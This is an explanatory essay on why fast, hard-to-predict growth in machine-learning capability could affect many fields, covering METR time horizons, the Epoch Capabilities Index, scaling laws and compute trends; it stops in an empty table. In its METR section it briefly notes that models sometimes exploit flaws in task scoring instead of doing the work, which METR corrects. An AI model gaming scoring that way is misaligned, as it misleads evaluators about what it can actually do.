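# Why fast, hard-to-model growth in machine learning could affect many fields

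## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Machine learning means building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. It is the method behind nearly all current artificial intelligence (AI), and over the past decade and a half the systems built with it have become much better at a widening list of tasks. Many researchers and forecasters conclude that large effects across many fields are a serious possibility, because the growth is fast, nobody can model it well, and the same methods work in many fields. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make one version of this argument in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that AI is advancing exponentially, that people tend to underestimate exponential change because they expect it to follow a straight line, and that the technology can enter virtually every sector of the economy. They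 also concede that nobody yet knows whether the exponential trend holds for real-world tasks, and much of the dispute over the argument is about this point.

### Machine learning, models and benchmarks

Translation software was an early example of the shift from hand-written rules to learning from data. As IEEE Spectrum's *Deep Learning’s Diminishing Returns* recounts, the first programs followed rules that grammar experts had designed. As more text became available, developers turned to statistical methods that learned from it, and later to deep learning. Jordan and Mitchell's *Machine learning* defines the field by the question of how to build computers that improve automatically through experience.

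The improvement is in the model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes an input, such as a photograph or half a sentence, and returns an output, such as a label or the next word. Training sets the adjustable values. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that the leading models depend on. The model is a neural network, made of layers of small calculating units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. During training, the network produces an output for each example, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the next attempt. After enough examples, the early layers of an image model respond to edges and simple shapes, and the deeper ones to faces and objects. The first stage of training,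 on billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, developers refine the result, for instance by rewarding the model for good outputs.

Engineers never write down what a face looks like. Developers choose the data, the size of the network and the training objective, then have to test the finished model to find out what it can do. They mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. A model's capability is what it can do when somebody tests it.

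Bengio and colleagues warn that a model may have seen a benchmark's questions during training, which inflates its score, and that good scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. Each benchmark also covers a limited range of difficulty, and models soon reach the top of that range, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

### Capability, use and effect

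*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), separates three stages that public discussion often runs together: capability, deployment and transformation. A capability exists as soon as one system has it, perhaps only inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when the capability is part of widely used products or ways of working. Transformation begins when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security on a significant scale. Sarma and colleagues point out that an AI researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things.

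The gaps between the stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software can spread faster. ChatGPT, the chatbot from the AI company OpenAI, reached 100 million users within two months, and Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. These counts measure use and are weak evidence of effect. Bengio and colleagues cite some studies in which programmers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20 to 30% faster, and another in which experienced programmers became 19% slower on complex tasks while believing that the tools were helping. Those tools are now old, and the percentages may have changed. But the programmers in all these studies used capable tools, and the effect was positive in some studies and negative in another.

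### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic charts

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. The pattern arises, as the research institute Epoch AI explains in *AI in 2030*, when growth is proportional to current size, as with money at compound interest. One can express the pace as a growth rate (the proportional increase per period) or as a doubling time. If a quantity starts at *y*₀ and doubles every *T* months, its value after *t* months is

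*y* = *y*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*).

A quantity that doubles every 4 months doubles three times in a year, so it grows by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, or 700% a year. In three years it doubles nine times and grows by a factor of 2⁹ = 512.

| Months | Value | Gain over the year | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 24 | 64 | 56 | 6 |
| 36 | 512 | 448 | 9 |

On an ordinary chart, equal heights stand for equal amounts. The first year's gain of 7 is almost invisible next to the third year's 448, so the curve looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply. A logarithmic chart gives equal height to equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 8 is as tall as the step from 64 to 512, because each is a factor of 8. It in effect plots the last column of the table, which rises by 3 every year and so forms a straight line. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the formula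 into log *y* = log *y*₀ + *t*/*T*, the equation of a line with slope 1/*T*. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means that the doubling time has changed.

Small differences in the estimated doubling time produce large differences in forecasts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the length of task that leading models can complete. O'Neill and colleagues, using data from 2019 to 2025, put it at about seven months. Over three years, task length would grow about 35-fold at the slower rate and 512-fold at the faster one. The choice of what to measure matters even more. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that the yearly output of AI papers and patents doubled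 about every ten years over the long run, while their benchmark-based measures doubled every two and a half to three years. All of these trends are exponential, so describing growth as exponential gives very little information about its speed.

People have used such trend lines to predict the future of computing since Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By the time researchers returned to deep neural networks in the late 2000s, decades of better hardware had made computers roughly ten million times faster, and after 2012 deep learning broke records in one task after another. Developers also began to use much more computing power. According to estimates that Douglas and Verstyuk quote, the computation used to train milestone models doubled every 18 months between 1952 and 2010 and every 6 months between 2010 and 2022. The present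 concern grew out of the fact that the newer trend lines are partly about tasks that people do for a living, while Moore's law was about components.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument is short.

1. Capability is growing fast.
2. The growth is hard to model: nobody can say reliably how long it will last, how fast it will run or which abilities will come next.
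3. The same methods serve many fields.
4. Capability can turn into effects, because people can put a capable model to use and the use can change what they produce, earn or risk.

It follows that broad effects across many fields are a serious possibility, of uncertain size and date.

The conclusion is that growth in machine learning could affect many fields, which is a much weaker claim than that it will. The stronger claim would require showing that growth continues, that it carries over to most fields and that every obstacle to use is overcome, all by some date. The weaker one requires only that this course of events be likely enough to deserve attention. Suppose a sceptic gives premise 1 an even chance, premise 3 an even chance if premise 1 is true, and premise 4 an even chance if both are. The chance of all three is then one in eight, which is too low to justify predicting an upheaval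 but high enough that few people would ignore it. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, where planners prepare for plausible and consequential contingencies without first agreeing on their probability.

Premise 2 concerns how wide the range of outcomes is, so it does not appear in that sum. If someone found a good model of the growth, a forecast would replace the argument, and that forecast might be of enormous effects or of hardly any.

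The newest evidence for premise 1 comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and development, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. METR also reviewed internal data at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. By October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful from the published report, so outsiders can't verify a good deal of this.

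Premise 1 would fail if growth stopped on most measures, or if the measures did not track ability at real work. The technology writer Naam argues the second point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He says that data from OpenAI and Google about AI use inside those companies imply far shorter tasks than the benchmark trends do, and that the gap is widening. He attributes part of the gap to selection, since test designers favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong. This is a serious objection to the steepest trend lines, but it does less damage to the premise, because Naam still calls the abilities impressive and task lengths at OpenAI still grew between June and October, though much more slowly than forecast.

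Refuting premise 2 would take, roughly, a forecasting model that had several times correctly predicted which new abilities would appear and when. Epoch AI comes closest, in work commissioned by Google DeepMind. Training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and someone who extended the 2020 trend could have predicted the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. Once models begin to improve at a task as developers scale them up, they usually keep improving. But Epoch AI acknowledges that this pattern doesn't show when an entirely new ability will appear, because a score no better than chance doesn't indicate how much more compute a model needs. The premise therefore survives in a narrower form than its supporters sometimes give it. The inputs to training and the scores that have already begun to improve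 are fairly predictable, but other developments, including new abilities, are not.

Other work also suggests that this growth is hard to model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a race between forces that speed progress up and forces that slow it down, and says the difference between them is hard to measure in the early phase. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the growth rate of AI's research output per unit of compute as the most important uncertainty, and notes that estimates of it vary tenfold between sources. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) was meant to forecast capability milestones but became an audit of the data after its author found that benchmarks had changed scale between versions and that testing procedures had shifted. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the professional forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026)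 called the AI-driven acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic "very unexpected". The most bullish of them had given even odds that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would arrive before 2029. Within days of METR's report, all of them expected it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

Premise 3 has a long record of support. In 2015, Jordan and Mitchell already listed health care, manufacturing, education, finance, policing and marketing among the fields using machine learning, and Brookings' *what is machine learning* singles out deep learning for working well across so many domains. But recent gains may be mostly limited to work that a computer can check, which would weaken the premise. Developers have made much of their progress in programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for a correct answer. This method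 is harder to use where nobody can quickly say what counts as correct. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. If that pattern held indefinitely, the argument would apply only to the checkable parts of each field, though those parts are not small because many fields rely on software and calculation.

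Premise 4 would be false if something prevented even very capable models from having effects. The known obstacles mostly delay the effects, and the conclusion doesn't depend on when they happen. For example, Epoch AI expects that any drugs approved by 2030 are already in development, so better models for designing molecules will hardly change which drugs are available before then. The size of the effects is much more contested. In the studies that O'Neill and colleagues compare, low estimates have AI adding a few percent to world output over a decade, and high ones have growth itself accelerating explosively. O'Neill and colleagues attribute most of this spread to different assumptions about capability. AI researchers tend to assume general intelligence, while most economists assume systems roughly like those that existed when they wrote.

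## What it means to say that capability grows exponentially

Capability has no natural unit, so "capability doubles every four months" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a quantity to represent capability. That choice can determine whether the growth is exponential, linear or S-shaped. Two measures dominate the debate. METR's time horizon rates models by how many hours the tasks they can do would take a human, and it has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, has risen roughly in a straight line. These two findings are compatible because of how each measure works.

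### How METR measures a time horizon

METR wanted a measure that would outlast individual benchmarks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single test had questions both easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely produce a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025, which write complex programs. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and placed all the tasks on one scale, based on how long each takes a skilled person. The easiest set has 66 single-step software tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, has problems on which most human experts make progress when given eight hours.

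Some of the tasks are substantial. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one in which the programmer must match payments that arrive out of order, from different time zones and in different currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and the task took human experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would (the geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours). For tasks without reliable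 human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality testing.

Next, the model attempts every task six times, for about a thousand runs in total. It works inside software that gives it tools and lets it take many steps. Staff look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In symbols, with *t* for the human time, the curve is

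*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

The fit gives values for *h* and *β*. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because when *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The parameter *β* describes how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length, shorter than *h*, at which the same curve passes through 80%.

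The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that when METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, it found a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of just 27 minutes. The ratio is nearly 11, or about 3.4 halvings, so *β* is about 0.4. The same curve implies a success rate of about 71% on one-hour tasks and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. The seven-second figure is unreliable because it depends entirely on the shape of the curve far from most of the data. METR declines to publish 99% horizons for much the same reason. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

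The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic chart and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel.

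### The series from 2019 to 2026

The figures below for GPT-3.5 and later models are METR's estimates, as rounded by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figures for the two oldest models come from METR's original set of measurements.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
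| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR has changed its tasks and corrected its analysis, so the estimate for a single model can differ between versions. Elsewhere in METR's material, for instance, the estimate for GPT-5 is 2 hours and 17 minutes. After METR enlarged the task set, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) combined the old estimates for the earliest models with new ones for the rest. It found the same long-run doubling time as before, 196 days or about seven months, though the points fit a straight line slightly less closely.

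The worse fit is a sign that the pace has changed. The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, doubling about every six months. It then grew 18-fold in the 14 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every three and a half. METR's original report raised the possibility of a speed-up, but had only six data points to support it. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* treats the larger dataset as confirmation, and estimates that the horizon has grown about tenfold a year since 2024, doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute spending and so has less room to grow.

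The estimate of the recent growth rate depends heavily on the last data point, Claude Opus 4.6. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for that model runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since o1 would be nearly five months if the true value were 5 hours, and about two months if it were 66. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who described the measurement as "extremely noisy". The exponential pattern over seven years is therefore much better established than the doubling time over the past two years.

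### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI starts from benchmark scores that already exist, and so covers a wider range of abilities than METR's software tasks. Since each benchmark covers only a limited range of difficulty, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* joins many of them together with a method close to item response theory, the statistical technique that examiners use to estimate the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. The formula is

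score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α_b*(*C_m* − *D_b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *C_m* is the capability of model *m*, *D_b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α_b* is a slope that describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 4, a model half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty would score 88%, and a model half a unit below it would score 12%.

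A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. That is enough because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, so two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that share a test with each.

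The formula doesn't use release dates. Even so, when the authors plotted capability against time, the best models rose along a fairly straight line, at 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval: 0.45 to 0.67). A year's progress is about equal to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI publishes the index in different units but uses the same approach.

The ECI's units are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would multiplying them all by a positive number and dividing every slope by it. Assigning WinoGrande, an older and easy benchmark, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one fixes the scale. As with Celsius, where 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, differences are meaningful but ratios aren't. Exponential growth is a claim about ratios, so it makes no sense to ask how often the ECI itself doubles.

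The authors also assume, for simplicity, that one number can describe a model, though they acknowledge this is false. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The formula still explains about 80% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, so one number seems to capture most of the differences between models.

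### The same progress on three scales

The two measures connect through a fitted formula. The Rosetta Stone authors took METR's horizons for about 60% of the models that both datasets covered, fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and checked it on the remaining 40%. The result was

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × *C* − 4.58),

with a correlation high enough to account for 85% of the variation. GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, comes out at just under 4 minutes, and GPT-5, with 2.65, at about 3 hours. Both are close to METR's own figures, although one or both may have been among the models behind the fit.

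The horizon is an exponential function of capability, so adding a fixed amount to capability multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. An extra 0.55 units multiplies it by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6. Steady capability growth of 0.55 units a year therefore doubles the horizon about every four months (the paper's main text rounds this less carefully, to five).

As a rule of thumb, a gain of about 5 points on the published index (ECI) corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At roughly the recent pace of 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times a year, or once every four months. This rule agrees with the fitted formula if 15 points and 0.55 units describe the same year of progress. The formula is for the 50% horizon, but METR finds very similar trends for both horizons.

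The table applies the rule to an imaginary series of models whose 80% horizon starts at one minute. The last column shows their scores on a single benchmark of intermediate difficulty, as predicted by the ECI formula.

| Year | Gain on the ECI | 80% time horizon | Score on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 minute | 1% |
| 1 | 15 | 8 minutes | 10% |
| 2 | 30 | 1 hour 4 minutes | 50% |
| 3 | 45 | 8 hours 32 minutes | 90% |
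| 4 | 60 | 68 hours | 99% |

Every column describes the same models. Their progress is linear on the index and exponential in human working time. On the benchmark, it is slow at first, very fast between years 1 and 3, and then appears to stop. Somebody who watched only the benchmark would report a sudden breakthrough followed by a plateau, but both would be effects of the benchmark's scale.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark data are only ordinal, meaning they can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. On that view, questions such as whether progress is speeding up have no answer until somebody finds a scale on which equal steps are equal gains in ability. The objection still applies to the ECI, even though it leaves out dates. Its straight line depends partly on the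 choice of σ, the function that turns capability into scores, and a different function would stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

The objection is correct about capability in the abstract, but human working time, unlike an index score, has a unit that is useful outside the test. Employers buy work by the hour, and a model that can take over a day-long task is useful in a different way from one that can take over a one-minute task. Someone who cares about that difference can reasonably ask how the time horizon grows without settling what capability "really" is.

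However, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rises close to steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

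The growth from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 lies mostly in the stretch where doublings are easier, so it probably overstates how much the models improved in those 21 months. The growth since then lies in the stretch where doublings are harder, yet they came faster. Fithian's correction therefore weakens the evidence that progress has followed a single exponential since 2019, but if anything it makes the recent speed-up more impressive.

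### Reliability, artificial tasks and the human sample

METR's own staff think people over-interpret the chart, according to one of them, Sydney Von Arx, whom the journalist Derek Thompson quotes. The critics differ mainly in how much they think the chart shows when it isn't over-interpreted.

Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks and technical report, but he considers the premise flawed. He objects in part to the 50% threshold. A worker who fails half the time would not last long in most jobs, and the threshold produces far longer horizons than a stricter one would. The importance of this depends on how the output is used. A reader commenting on Marcus's later essay *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that a 50% success rate is very useful to a researcher who checks each result and discards the failures, but disastrous in a product whose output goes straight to customers.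 The commenter puts the bar for unsupervised commercial use between 95% and 99.9%.

METR finds that the 80% horizon grows at much the same rate as the 50% horizon. If so, models reach any given horizon a fixed period later under a stricter threshold. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gap of 3.4 doublings would amount to about 14 months at four months per doubling. But that model also gives reason not to rely too heavily on METR's finding, because its record 50% horizon came with an 80% horizon no longer than that of older models. Nobody has measured the trend at 99%, the level of reliability that many uses require.

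Marcus also objects to using human time to measure difficulty. Models can fail at things that take a person seconds, such as picking out the letter *r* in "strawberry", a well-known failure when he wrote in 2025. Fithian's results suggest that he is partly right, since human time predicts difficulty for AI over most of METR's range but not between 2 and 30 minutes. These results apply to software tasks, and METR does not claim that a model with a two-hour horizon can do everything a person can do in two hours. In other fields, METR has found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

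Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, mainly because its tasks are so unlike real work. He draws on METR's own list of the differences. A computer can score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgements. No other agents take part, so the model never has to cooperate or compete. Resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes carry a penalty in very few tasks.

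METR concedes nearly all of this, and has evidence that it matters. The models it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their success rates dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR adds that its two-hour tasks are ones that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and that an employee who already knows the project would be quicker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, so the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work was still well below METR's estimate for a model eight months older. But that success rate had doubled from 23% in March, so ability at real tasks was also rising quickly. Witkin is right that nobody should read a date for mass automation off METR's chart, but he overstates the case in saying that it shows almost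 nothing, because two very different sets of tasks both show rapid gains.

He also criticizes the sample of people who supplied the human times, calling it exceedingly small and biased and saying that METR drew it from its own circle. METR reports that a majority of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they are not typical programmers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such problems could matter. METR's published analysis treats each human time as exact and ignores failed attempts. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, the confidence intervals on the horizons widened by 14%. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either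 direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

This result is expected, because an error that makes every human time too long by the same factor raises the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests the one known candidate, which is plausible but can't be tested with the available data. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short relative to those for easy ones. The true doubling time would then probably be shorter than the published one. The human sample is therefore a good reason to doubt that a particular model's horizon is 12 hours rather than 6, but a much weaker reason to doubt that horizons are growing exponentially.

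### When models outgrow the tasks

The most serious problem for the time horizon in 2026 was a shortage of hard tasks. A logistic fit needs failures as well as successes. If a model solves nearly everything, the data set a lower bound on its horizon, but almost any higher value fits equally well. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems METR had, so its interval extends to 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

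The ECI has a related weakness at its upper end. When a benchmark is so new that almost every model fails it, the scores fall on the flat part of the curve, and the fit can't distinguish a hard benchmark from a very hard one. The Rosetta Stone paper says its method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The index can at least add new benchmarks as other people publish them.

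METR needs new human measurements for new tests, and these become more expensive as models improve. Each attempt to time a 16-hour task takes two working days of an expert's paid time, and a failed attempt yields no completion time. If horizons double every four months, the human work needed to time a task at the edge of a model's ability grows eightfold each year. According to the LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, many academics were shocked in 2024 when GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, cost about a hundred thousand dollars to make. The post also describes how Anthropic, when tests ran out, asked its own researchers whether Claude could fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher (they said no). Such a survey may well be sensible, but its result can't be plotted on a trend line.

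### METR's update of 20 November 2026

METR responded with a new set of tasks, some of which should take people far longer than any in the old set. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities continued to improve exponentially on the new chart. These results are evidence against the idea that the earlier trend only looked exponential because the tasks were running out.

The measurements are also less certain for the longest tasks, because the human times for those tasks are estimates. When METR timed an expert at one hour, the main uncertainty was whether that expert was typical. For a task that should take weeks, it is also uncertain whether anyone can judge in advance how long it would take. An error that grows with task length could distort the doubling time.

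METR also added more open-ended tasks, including some that require a researcher's judgement, and models did worse on these than on coding. They failed to design useful evaluations and scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the broader tasks and said the weak results didn't surprise him. He also said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

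Weak results on one occasion don't establish a growth rate. Judgement has not been measured over time in a series comparable to the one from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6, so it might be improving slowly, or as fast as coding from a lower start. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the recent speed-up may not extend to work that requires judgement, because the three measures that show it are concentrated in programming and mathematics.

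The trend also depends on which models are included. Kinniment and colleagues based the November update on public models, but AI companies have more capable ones that they have not released. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still defend a steady rate with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that Anthropic's internal models make this view untenable. If he is right, the best models are improving faster than the public record shows, at least on the tasks that METR and Epoch AI know how to score.

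## What drives the growth

Developers improve their models by buying more computation and by finding methods that get better results from the same amount. The steady trends of the past decade have depended on inputs that were also growing exponentially. More recently, the models have begun to help with the research, so the growth could in principle become self-reinforcing.

### Spending, chips and training compute

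*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of roughly two- to threefold. Chips and other hardware made up about half to two thirds of the cost, staff most of the rest, and electricity 2 to 6%. At that rate of growth, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

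Each dollar also buys more computation than it used to, though most of the growth in training compute came from larger budgets. *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, 2023) found that the computation per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, or grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. Multiplying this by the 2.4-fold yearly growth in spending gives about 3.4, somewhat less than the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measured. Lower-precision arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations per second, probably accounts for much of the difference.

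The budgets increasingly come from customers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. The combined growth rate could rise like this without either of the two main companies speeding up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so as Anthropic's share of the revenue increased, the combined rate moved closer to Anthropic's. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing at anything like that pace once it earns most of the revenue.

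### What more compute buys

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as developers increase the model's size, its training data and the computation they spend on it. For a language model, loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The best-known scaling law comes from Google DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they fitted the formula

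*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

*L* is the loss. *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their results:

- *E*, about 1.69, is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data. Nobody can predict text perfectly, because a sentence can usually continue in several reasonable ways.
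- *A*/*N*^*α*, with *A* about 406 and *α* about 0.34, is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- *B*/*D*^*β*, with *B* about 411 and *β* about 0.28, is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of data.

Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data. DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The loss formula gives 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Despite this small difference in loss, Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects.

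The constants are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the original data and found a loss floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, with exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. These values change the best balance between model size and data, and how much further the loss can fall. In both fits, each further cut in loss takes more compute than the last.

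A simpler version leaves out the floor and relates loss directly to compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, provided that the developer balanced size and data well. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold in a year and better algorithms make each operation worth three times as much. Effective compute, the product of the two, grows 15-fold. The new loss is

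15^(−0.05) ≈ 0.87

times the old one, a fall of about 13%. A second fall of 13% requires another 15-fold increase, for 225-fold in total. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million times the effective compute, which is a little over five years of growth at 15-fold a year.

Hoffmann's formula predicts a smaller improvement because it includes a minimum loss that scaling can't reduce. If a developer used 15 times Chinchilla's compute to make both the model and its training data about 3.9 times larger, the loss would fall from 1.94 to about 1.85, or a little over 4%.

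Steady gains have therefore needed exponentially growing inputs. If compute grew by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed factor, the yearly gains would shrink. This helps explain how progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index can be linear while the inputs to that progress multiply.

### Better algorithms

An algorithmic improvement lets a developer reach the same result with less computation, for example through a better network design or a better way of adjusting the weights. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured these gains in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using more than 200 results on standard language tests from 2012 to 2023. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold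 to 5.3-fold.

| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
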